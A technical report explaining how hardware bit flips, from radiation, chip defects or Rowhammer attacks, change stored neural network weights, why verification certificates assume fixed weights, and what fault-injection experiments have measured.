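# Bit flips in hardware and the verified properties of neural networks

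## What a neural network certificate says, and what it assumes about the hardware

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of stored numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network then multiplies and adds them with an input to produce an output, such as a label for an image or a manoeuvre for an aircraft. Formal verification means trying to prove statements about a program for all inputs of some kind, instead of testing it on a sample of them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been able to do this for neural networks of modest size. The result, called a certificate, is a proved statement that the network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a stated region.

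The proof applies to one exact set of weights. A computer stores weights as bits in physical memory, where a 0 sometimes turns into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Such a bit flip can be accidental or deliberate. The computer then keeps running a network, but with weights that differ from those in the proof. In this report, "verified weights" means the weights the proof covers, and "running weights" means the weights in memory when the network runs.

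### The network and the query

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values of the nodes in the previous layer by its weights, sums the products and adds one more stored number, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer $i$ as

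$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

where $V_i$ holds the node values, $W_i$ the weights and $B_i$ the biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces raw scores, one for each class or action. Biases sit in memory beside the other weights and can flip in the same way, so "weights" will include them from here on. The letter $\theta$ stands for all of them together, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the output on input $x$.

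The running example in *Reluplex* is a network with one input $x$, two hidden nodes and one output. The hidden nodes compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output adds them, each with weight 1. The network therefore outputs $|x|$. For example, it outputs $0.5$ for both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$.

A verification query has the form "for every input $x$ in region $X$, the output of the network with weights $\theta$ satisfies $\varphi$." The most studied case is local robustness. Here $X$ is built around one image that the network labels correctly, and it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most some small $\delta$. The condition $\varphi$ is that the label stays the same. This means that the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, must be positive throughout $X$.

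Other queries encode a rule that engineers want the system to obey. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues checked says that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at the system's own aircraft, which is moving at 980 feet per second or more. Their verifier, Reluplex, proved this rule for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just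 under eight hours total. It also found an input on which a network broke a different rule, about large vertical separation. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad input between two tested ones.

ACAS Xu has remained a standard benchmark, and its networks were still used in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each query file in the competition defines what a counterexample to the property would look like, and a tool either finds one or proves that none exists.

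### How a verifier reaches an answer

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every node, layer by layer. In the sign-stripping network, if $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, both hidden nodes lie between 0 and 1 after their ReLUs. A few additions then prove that the output lies between 0 and 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. They don't prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though its real maximum is 1, because the method bounds each hidden node separately and so doesn't use the fact that the two can never be positive together.

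The example shows the difference between soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Plain bound propagation is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes returns only "unknown". Soundness matters more to anyone who relies on the result, and the competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one.

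Splitting the region recovers the lost precision. On the half from 0 to 1, the second hidden node is always 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds, so the limit of 1.5 holds over the whole region. This procedure is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines it with a tighter form of propagation that uses linear functions as bounds instead of pairs of numbers. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer program.

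A mixed-integer linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns may take only whole values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how to write a whole ReLU network this way without approximating it. Suppose a node receives $x$, known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and outputs $y = \max(x, 0)$. They add a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

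$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u \cdot a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a)$$

With $a = 1$ the inequalities force $y = x$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. A solver searches the region for an input that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If no combination of switches allows such an input, the certificate holds. Bounds from propagation also help, because a node whose input cannot change sign needs no switch. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and each allowed to change by up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for the rest.

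Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an exact method to be fast in every case. Their own tool timed out on 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks when checking one property.

Randomised smoothing gives up the exact analysis and works on much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one: add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and answer with the class that comes up most often. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other class. They prove that the answer cannot change for any shift of the input shorter (in Euclidean length) than

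$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The theorem itself is exact, but nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them from samples. The certificate is therefore statistical: it carries a small chance of being wrong, which the user chooses in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

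### The weights are constants

All of these methods let the input vary but keep $\theta$ fixed. Bound propagation multiplies intervals by specific weight values. In the mixed-integer program, the weights are the coefficients of the constraints, and Tjeng and colleagues define the network with a "(fixed) vector of weights". One reason is technical, since the logic underlying Reluplex permits multiplication only if one of the two factors is a known constant. The product of an unknown weight and an unknown signal is not linear, so methods for linear constraints no longer apply.

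Smoothing also assumes fixed weights. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, but the probabilities in the formula come from sampling one classifier, with one $\theta$, and the noise goes into the input. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, make the general point that one has to randomise whatever one wants to protect from changes. They wanted protection against tampered training labels, so they put the noise on the labels. Smoothing for images puts it on the pixels, so it does not protect against a changed weight.

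So the proof covers only the $\theta$ it was written for. The sign-stripping network from earlier has a certificate that its output stays below 1.5. If the machine stores the weight from the first hidden node to the output as the four-bit integer 0001, and the second bit from the right flips, the weight becomes 3, and at $x = 1$ the output is 3. The old proof is still correct, but it is about the network with the original weight. A changed weight does not always break the property. If the same weight had become 0, the output would still stay below 1.5, but showing this would take a new argument.

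Verification researchers have long discussed a related gap between the arithmetic in the proof and the arithmetic on the chip. Most verifiers treat weights and signals as real numbers, but processors round them. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) argue that a verification problem must specify both the network and the arithmetic that will execute it. They cite Jia and Rinard, who built inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved its real-number version robust. Verifiers also round, and Katz and colleagues concede that their implementation therefore does not guarantee soundness, although their algorithm on paper does. The 2026 competition still needed special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they are valid.

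Rounding stays the same as long as the software and the processor do, so an analyst can in principle build the exact rounding into the proof. Henzinger and colleagues do this for quantised networks, which store weights as small integers with a shared scale. A bit flip, by contrast, is an event that can happen months after the proof is finished.

### Where flips come from

Some bit flips come from radiation. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, or an alpha particle from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging, can deposit enough charge to change a stored bit without damaging the chip. Other flips come from defects or wear in the chip itself. Certain memory cells hold their charge poorly from manufacture, and transistors degrade with age, so a part that passed its factory tests may start to return wrong bits when it runs hot or its voltage sags. A defective multiplier may also give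 wrong products for a few combinations of operands and correct products for the rest, without the processor reporting an error. Engineers call any unreported wrong value silent data corruption, whatever its cause.

An attacker can flip bits deliberately with a technique called Rowhammer. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics processors. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows, which makes them leak faster. A program that opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit, even though the program never accesses that cell and may not have permission to.

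*RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the 2014 paper that introduced the RowHammer effect to the academic literature, reports flips in 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014. According to the retrospective *RowHammer* (2019), the flips occur at consistently predictable locations, which makes them useful to an attacker. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

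Graphics processors (GPUs), where most large networks run, looked safer until recently. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such flips on a GPU. There were eight on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on the other two GPU models tested, and a single flip was enough to ruin an image classifier. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction switched off, as well as some flips that got past the A6000's error correction.

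A flip's effect on a certificate depends on how long the wrong value lasts. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes flips in the memory that stores a network's parameters from changes to signals during computation. A flip in a stored weight is persistent. It affects every later input until the weights are reloaded from a good copy. Until then, the machine computes a fixed function $f(x;\theta')$, where $\theta'$ includes the altered weight. One could run the verification query on this function too, if one knew $\theta'$. An error in a computation is transient. It makes one signal wrong in one run, and the next run computes $f(x;\theta)$ again.

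The causes do not fit neatly under these two headings. A particle can strike either a memory cell or a circuit that is computing a sum. A damaged memory cell can corrupt a weight again right after the weight is reloaded. A defective multiplier makes errors that last only an instant but recur whenever it receives the same operands.

### Fault models

If any number of bits may flip, a network can turn into any other network of the same shape, and nobody can prove anything useful about it. An analysis therefore needs a fault model, which states the set of faults allowed. Zhang and colleagues allow faults in any $m$ parameters, with up to $n$ flipped bits in each. If $F(\theta)$ is the set of all weights that such faults can produce from $\theta$, the query becomes whether the output $f(x;\theta')$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $\theta'$ in $F(\theta)$ as well as every $x$ in $X$.

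Even a modest fault model covers many possible networks. An ACAS Xu network with 50 nodes in each of its six hidden layers has 13,305 weights and biases. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are 425,760 possible single-bit flips and about 90 billion possible pairs of flips.

Choosing a fault model requires a judgement about the hardware and who might attack it, which no theorem can settle. Zhang and colleagues assume by default that only one parameter is corrupted, because Rowhammer attackers have little control over where flips land and common tools typically manage only one. This was reasonable given the evidence they had. The number of flippable cells reported in *GPUThor* weakens the case for that assumption in graphics memory without error correction, although having many such cells doesn't necessarily let an attacker hit several chosen weights at once.

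## How one flipped bit changes a weight and spreads through the network

The damage from a flip depends on the number format and which bit flips. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one flip can change the value by about one part in ten million, while another can multiply it by more than $10^{38}$. The network then computes with the wrong weight, and later layers can absorb the error or enlarge it.

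### Integer weights

Quantised networks usually store their integers in two's complement. From right to left, the bits of an eight-bit number in this format are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128. The number 85 is 01010101, because 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. If the leftmost bit flips, the number becomes 85 − 128 = −43. With the bits numbered from 0 at the right, a flip in bit $k$ raises or lowers the integer by $2^k$.

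The network multiplies the integer by the scale to get the weight, so the scale is the size of one step. Designers commonly choose it so that the largest weight in a group gets the code 127. Flipping the leftmost bit moves the weight by 128 steps, half of its full range, as *SANAI* (2026) notes in its design of an error-correcting code for weights. This is the largest change a single flip can make. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) squares the change in steps from flipping each of the $B$ bits and adds the squares to get $(4^B-1)/3$. For eight bits the sum is 21,845, and the leftmost bit contributes 16,384, or three quarters.

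Narrow integers have so few possible values that an analyst can list every outcome of a bit flip. Zhang and colleagues do this for a four-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one of its bits gives 7, −5, −3 or −2.

A bit flip can produce a weight code outside the range the software uses. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) keeps weight codes between −127 and 127 because excluding −128 allows faster arithmetic, but flipping the leftmost bit of a zero weight produces −128.

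### Floating-point weights

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. The 32-bit format has one sign bit $b$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $e$, and 23 fraction bits $m$ (the mantissa). Its value is

$$w = (-1)^b \times 1.m \times 2^{e-127}$$

For example, the weight 0.078125, which is $1.25 \times 2^{-4}$, has a stored exponent of 123, or 01111011 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 123 + 128 = 251, and the weight becomes $1.25 \times 2^{124}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{37}$. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the same calculation for a weight twice as large, 0.15625, which becomes $1.25 \times 2^{125}$.

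Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out the general rules. A sign flip changes a weight by twice its size. A flip in one fraction bit changes it by at most half its size. A flip in exponent bit $p$ multiplies it by $2^{2^p}$ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Division pulls the weight towards zero, so the change is smaller than the weight. In the example, only two of the eight exponent bits are 0. Flipping one of them turns 0.078125 into 1.25, and the other is the highest bit.

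The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, and nearly all weights are that small. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) found that more than 99.9% of the parameters in its networks, which label every pixel of a driving scene, were below 2. A flip in this bit therefore almost always enlarges the weight, and it turns a weight of exactly zero into 2.

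The flip does the most damage to weights between 1 and 2. Their stored exponent is 127, or 01111111, and the flip makes it 11111111, a pattern the format reserves for special values. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in that range becomes "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result. Every sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. Even a signal of zero gives NaN when multiplied by the corrupted weight, because the standard defines both zero times infinity and zero times NaN as NaN.

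The two common 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. Float16 has five exponent bits, ten fraction bits and an offset of 15 instead of 127. It stores 0.078125 with exponent 11, so flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent to 27 and the weight to $1.25 \times 2^{12} = 5{,}120$. Bfloat16 keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but only seven fraction bits. Its wide range makes training more stable, but the same flip again produces $1.25 \times 2^{124}$. In both formats, weights between 1 and 2 still turn into infinity or NaN. Lin and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of float16 weights in a real attack on a GPU.

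Faults that change several bits at once produce the same extremes. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a single electromagnetic pulse aimed at a chip turned about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in each block of memory into NaN and pushed others beyond $10^{30}$. With float16 weights, about 0.1% became NaN.

A bounded change to a weight can still matter. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that carefully chosen sign flips often harmed image models more than flips in the highest exponent bit did.

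### Biases in integer-only networks

A quantised network with eight-bit weights can have wider biases. Some chips run the whole network in integers. They multiply each eight-bit weight code by an eight-bit code for the activation, the value that a node passes on, and add the products in a 32-bit accumulator. If one weight step is worth $s_w$ and one activation step $s_a$, then one step of the product is worth $s = s_w s_a$. The software stores the bias as a 32-bit integer in the same unit $s$, so that the chip can add it directly. A flip in bit $k$ of the bias therefore moves it by $s \cdot 2^k$, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*.

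Suppose $s_w = 1/128$ and $s_a = 1/32$, so $s = 1/4096$, and a bias of 0.078125 has the code 320. A flip in bit 12 moves the bias by 1, a flip in bit 16 by 16, and a flip in bit 30 by 262,144. Suppose also that the sums in this channel (all the outputs that share the bias) normally lie between −8 and 8, and that the chip clips the result to the range from 0 to 8. For every input, an upward shift of 16 or more then puts every output of the channel at 8, and a downward shift of that size puts every output at 0. A flip in any of bits 16 to 31, half of the bits in the bias, has this effect.

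A flip in an eight-bit weight changes a sum by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640 accumulator steps, and only when the activation has its highest possible code. Flipping bit 15 of the bias changes the sum by more, 32,768 steps, and does so whatever the activations are, because the bias is added to every sum.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues saw this saturation in their quantised networks. In the final layer of the ReLU version, flipping any of bits 17 to 30 of a bias had the same effect, because the change was already large enough at bit 17. The direction of the change depended on the bias's sign. In two's complement, the unused high bits of a small positive number are 0, so flipping one raises the bias, and the network assigns that bias's class to every pixel. In a small negative number those bits are 1, so flipping one lowers the bias, and the class disappears from the output.

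The table shows three bit flips applied to the same value in each format. The eight-bit row uses a scale of $s = 1/128$, so 0.078125 has the integer code 10, and the bias row uses $s = 1/4096$.

| Format of 0.078125 | Lowest bit flips | Highest bit below the sign flips | Sign bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.078125007 | $1.25 \times 2^{124}$ | −0.078125 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0786 | $1.25 \times 2^{124}$ | −0.078125 |
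| float16 | 0.0782 | 5,120 | −0.078125 |
| Eight-bit integer weight | 0.0859 | 0.578 | −0.922 |
| 32-bit integer bias | 0.0784 | 262,144.08 | −524,287.92 |

Not every quantised network stores its biases this way. Zhang and colleagues analyse a scheme that gives biases the same narrow width as weights, which removes the problem. PyTorch, a software library, keeps the biases of quantised layers in floating point, so the exponent arithmetic applies to them. Quantised language models often keep their normalisation weights in 32-bit floats too. This report calls such parameters high-precision tensors (a tensor is an array of numbers). In the six image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues examined, eight-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a random flip will usually miss the high-precision ones. But an attacker can target them, which is the idea behind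 CoarseHammer, an attack built by the same group.

### Shared scales

The scale is itself a stored number. A common scheme recovers a weight from its integer code $q$ as

$$w = S(q - Z)$$

where $S$ is the scale, usually a floating-point number, and $Z$ is the zero-point, the code that represents a weight of zero. A flip in $q$ changes one weight. A flip in bit $k$ of $Z$ shifts every weight in the group by $S \cdot 2^k$, all in the same direction. A flip in an exponent bit of $S$ multiplies every weight in the group by the same power of two, and a flip in its sign bit reverses them all.

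Bacellar and colleagues describe a flip in a shared scale or zero-point as a rare failure with a large effect. If a layer has 2,500 eight-bit weights, like the larger layers of an ACAS Xu network, and they share one 32-bit scale and one eight-bit zero-point, those two numbers take up 40 of the layer's 20,040 bits. A random flip therefore has a 1 in 501 chance of hitting them. Sharing a scale among fewer weights limits the damage from each hit but makes hits more frequent. With a separate 32-bit scale for each row of 50 weights and no zero-point, a flip in a scale affects only 50 weights, but the scales take up 7.4% of the bits.

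In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a whole layer by a positive factor multiplies all the final scores by that factor, so the highest score stays the highest and the label does not change. With biases or clipping, the scores no longer all scale by the same factor. A property that limits the size of an output, such as the 1.5 limit on the sign-stripping network, can fail even when the ranking of the scores does not change.

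### From the weight to the node

A node multiplies each weight by an activation $a$ and adds up the products. If a flip changes one weight by $\Delta w$, the sum shifts by

$$\Delta z = \Delta w \cdot a$$

In the sign-stripping network, the flip raised the first hidden node's outgoing weight from 1 to 3, so $\Delta w = 2$. At $x = 0.25$ the node's activation is 0.25, so the output rises by 0.5. At $x = -0.5$ the ReLU sets the activation to 0, so the output is still the correct 0.5. Someone who tested the network only on negative inputs would find nothing wrong with it.

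In the four-bit example of Zhang and colleagues, the weight is stored as the integer −1 with a scale of 1/7, so its value is about −0.14. For one input it multiplies an activation of 1, and the two classes score 0 and −0.14. Flipping the leftmost bit changes the stored integer to 7 and the weight's value to 7 × 1/7 = 1. The second class's score rises to 1, so the network's label changes from the first class to the second.

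If the flipped weight feeds a hidden node, the shift passes through that node's ReLU. If the node was inactive and its sum stays below zero, nothing changes. If the node was already active, a positive shift passes in full, but a negative shift can at most switch the node off, so the error it causes never exceeds the node's correct activation. This asymmetry is one reason Hong and colleagues found enlarged positive weights more dangerous than enlarged negative ones. An activation function that lets negative values through does not limit negative shifts in this way.

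Some activation functions limit errors in both directions by keeping their output within a fixed range. ReLU6, a variant of ReLU, outputs values between 0 and 6, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs values between 0 and 1. Even a weight of $10^{37}$ can therefore shift a node's activation by no more than the width of that range. This limit doesn't hold for NaN. In the sigmoid networks of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, almost all the errors from flips in the highest exponent bit came from weights between 1 and 2, which those flips turn into NaN.

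### Weights used at many positions

In a fully connected layer, each weight is used in one sum per input. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, slides a small filter over the image and reuses the same weights at every position. If the layer's output is 224 positions wide and 224 high, each filter weight is used in 50,176 sums. A flipped bit in that weight changes every sum where the weight is multiplied by a nonzero activation. The next layer's filters usually combine all of the previous layer's channels, so the error can spread to every channel of the next layer's output.

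Pooling offers limited protection against such an error. Max pooling replaces a small patch of activations, often two by two, with the largest of them. If one activation is too low, a correct neighbour may hide the error, but an activation that is much too high becomes the output. Average pooling over four activations cuts an error in one of them to a quarter. But if the error comes from a flipped bit in a filter weight, all four activations may have shifted together, and their average then shifts too. Pooling therefore works better against a transient error in a single activation than against a persistent error in a weight that all four share.

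Abumandour and colleagues measured how far single bit flips spread by counting the activations that changed by more than 10%. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a flip in a high-precision tensor changed a median of 54% of activations by that much, compared with a median of 1% for a flip in a quantised weight.

### Normalisation and depth

Normalisation layers rescale signals to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, does this during training with statistics from the current batch of examples. After training, those statistics are constants, so the layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers and passes an abnormal spike on. The layer's learned multiplier is also a weak point because it applies to a whole channel and is usually close to 1, where a flip in the highest exponent bit can produce infinity or NaN. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found this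 multiplier to be the most sensitive parameter in their floating-point networks.

Language models use forms of normalisation that compute the statistics afresh each time. One of them divides a list of numbers by their root mean square. If the list has 3,072 entries and an error makes one of them enormous, the root mean square is roughly that entry divided by $\sqrt{3072}$. After the division, the bad entry is about 55 and all the others are close to 0. The layer therefore limits the size of the outlier but erases the information in the other 3,071 entries.

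Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model of how an error spreads through many layers, in which each layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain $\lambda$. After a single flip, the error $n$ layers later is $\lambda^n$ times its starting size. A gain of 0.8 leaves 11% of the error after ten layers, while a gain of 1.2 makes it six times as large. Real layers have different gains for different inputs and directions, so the model shows the trend but doesn't predict the error of a particular network.

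Experiments on language models disagree about whether an error fades as it passes through more blocks. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the signals of three models and found that faults in the early and middle blocks did little, while faults in the last three or four did more. They argue that later blocks have a chance to correct an early error, but no block follows the last one to correct its errors. Within a block, layers that widen the signal diluted errors and layers that narrow it concentrated them, although this pattern rests on only a handful of layer types. Ko and colleagues instead stress that attention, which mixes information between words, can carry an error from one word to others, and that residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, can preserve it from block to block.

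The number format probably explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues ran these tests in float16, where an exponent flip multiplies a value by at most 65,536. Ko and colleagues used bfloat16, where the factor can reach $2^{128}$. Later blocks may be able to dilute the largest float16 errors but not the largest bfloat16 errors.

A flipped weight can also corrupt more computations than the transient faults in those layer-by-layer tests. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the same weights. Huang and colleagues point out that a flip in a weight affects every later pass, while a flip in a signal corrupts only one. A wrong weight can also corrupt the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. Reloading a good copy of the weight does not repair the cached entries, so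 the error can persist in a conversation until the software clears or recomputes them.

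## What experiments with flipped bits have found

The number format determines how much a flip changes a single weight. The damage to the whole network also depends on where that weight sits and which inputs the network receives, so researchers measure it by fault injection, which means flipping bits in a copy of the network and comparing its outputs with those of the intact one. Some experiments pick the bits at random to imitate faults caused by cosmic rays and ageing chips. Others search for the most harmful bits, as an attacker would, and a handful of these flips can break a network that still works after thousands of random ones.

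### How a fault-injection campaign works

In a campaign on stored weights, the software repeatedly picks one bit, flips it, runs the network on test inputs, records whether the result counts as a failure, and restores the bit. After enough repetitions, the share of flips that caused a failure estimates the probability that a random flip will cause one.

Researchers define failure in different ways, so their failure rates are hard to compare. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measure how many pixels of an image change class. Abumandour and colleagues count a run as a failure only when the model does no better than always giving the most common answer. Both tests are less strict than a certificate, because a network can lose its positive margin somewhere in a certified region long before its accuracy on test images changes.

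Large networks store too many bits for anyone to test them all. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues choose the number of injections for each layer with a standard formula from survey sampling:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and $p$ is the failure rate. The failure rate isn't known in advance, so they set $p$ to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. With a margin of 2.5%, $n$ levels off at 1,537 as $N$ grows. The ACAS Xu network from earlier, with 425,760 stored bits, would need 1,532 injections, or 0.36% of its possible single flips.

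A sample of this size gives a good estimate of the average failure rate but can easily miss rare failures. Even if all 1,532 injections turned out harmless, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.2% at 95% confidence, or about 830 harmful bits in that network. Estimates for individual bit positions are also much less precise. If the 1,537 injections are spread evenly over 32 bit positions, each position gets about 48, and its margin of error grows to 14 percentage points.

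Narrower margins take a lot of computing time. *TreeFI* (2026) presents a method that uses the stored values of the weights to plan the injections, with a target margin of 1%. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, the method needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half. Two baseline methods needed 753,050 and 1,043,629 injections, which took about 15 and 20 hours. Across three networks, the average gap between its estimates and theirs was at most 0.0437 percentage points.

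### Random flips

In the 32-bit driving-scene network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, a bit flip changed the class of 4.21% of pixels on average. The standard deviation was 16.91 points, because most flips did nothing and a few changed most of the image. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid cut the average to 2.55%, and using an approximation of the sigmoid that takes less computation cut it to 2.30%. Without any flips, the overlap score between predicted and true regions fell from 88.5% with ReLU to 84.8% with the sigmoid and 82.7% with the approximation.

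The same group then pruned redundant filters from the ReLU network, cutting it from 31.14 million parameters to 0.32 million. The average damage per flip rose to 6.16%, since fewer of the remaining weights were redundant. But the smaller network has about 97 times fewer bits that can flip, so if every bit has the same chance of flipping, its expected damage over a year is about 66 times lower. After the group also quantised the network to eight-bit weights, the average damage per flip fell to 0.76%. The average was 28.23% when it included only the positions where flips had any effect, and almost all of those positions were in the 32-bit biases.

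Bacellar and colleagues flip many bits at once. Each bit of the network flips independently with some probability, and they average the accuracy over about 100 trials. The accuracy of their 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks fell to the level of random guessing when about one bit in 100,000 flipped. Networks with one-bit weights stayed usable until about one bit in 1,000 flipped, and at that rate the floating-point networks had lost about 62 points of accuracy.

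A rough count helps explain why the two floating-point formats fail at the same flip rate. In both formats, each parameter has one highest exponent bit. The group's usual test model, a network with one hidden layer of 256 nodes, has about 203,500 parameters when its inputs are the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. At a flip rate of one in 100,000, about two of the highest exponent bits flip per trial, and the chance that at least one flips is 87%. So the collapse begins roughly at the flip rate where this most damaging kind of flip becomes likely.

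Bacellar and colleagues also report that wide networks fail at lower flip rates than narrow ones. At the same flip rate, a network with 1,024 hidden nodes lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on digits, while one with 64 nodes was barely affected. They attribute this to errors that add up across a node's many inputs. But the comparison doesn't separate that cause from the number of flips, because the wide network has 16 times as many bits and so received about 260 flips per trial, compared with about 16 for the narrow one.

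The same paper's best results come from networks without numerical weights. In a lookup-table network, each node receives a few binary inputs, uses them as an address, and outputs the bit stored there. If a node has six inputs, a flip in one table entry changes its output for only one of the 64 possible input patterns, whereas a flipped weight affects every input for which its activation is not zero. The conventional networks were already down to chance accuracy with 1% of their stored bits flipped, while the lookup-table networks lost 2% of their accuracy with 10% flipped and 8% with 20% flipped.

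The tests covered small tasks involving digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and machine noises. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet replaced a large image or language model with lookup tables alone. They also assume that flips are independent, although real faults can hit neighbouring bits together. A certificate can fail even when average accuracy stays high, because the certified property must hold for every input in the certified region, and one wrong table entry breaks it if any input in that region uses that entry.

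*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random bit flips on OPT-125M, a small language model with eight-bit weights. Each of the 500 trials flipped about 200,000 bits in the main weight matrices, or three in every 10,000. Most trials left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2%) it rose above 100, which the researchers count as catastrophic. They then replayed the flips from some of these 26 trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

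Faults during computation are more often visible than faults in weights. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes 4,000 runs on each of several language models, with faults in the instructions that a GPU executes. One fault led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If the eight faults acted independently, the expected rate would be 85.9%, so they do not seem to noticeably reinforce or cancel each other. These rates are not comparable with those for weights, because abnormal behaviour here includes crashes and instructions do more than multiply weights.

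Engineers can use such experiments to decide which bits to protect. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) tests every bit position in 16-bit and 32-bit floats separately and derives a boundary for each format between the bits that need protection and those that don't. The boundary also held for random flips at realistic rates and for memory cells permanently stuck at one value. When one event flipped several neighbouring bits, each additional bit moved the boundary by at most one position. Most conditions used at least 35 test inputs. Even if none of 35 inputs shows a failure, the true share of affected inputs could be as high as 8%, so the boundary can guide design but is far from a proof.

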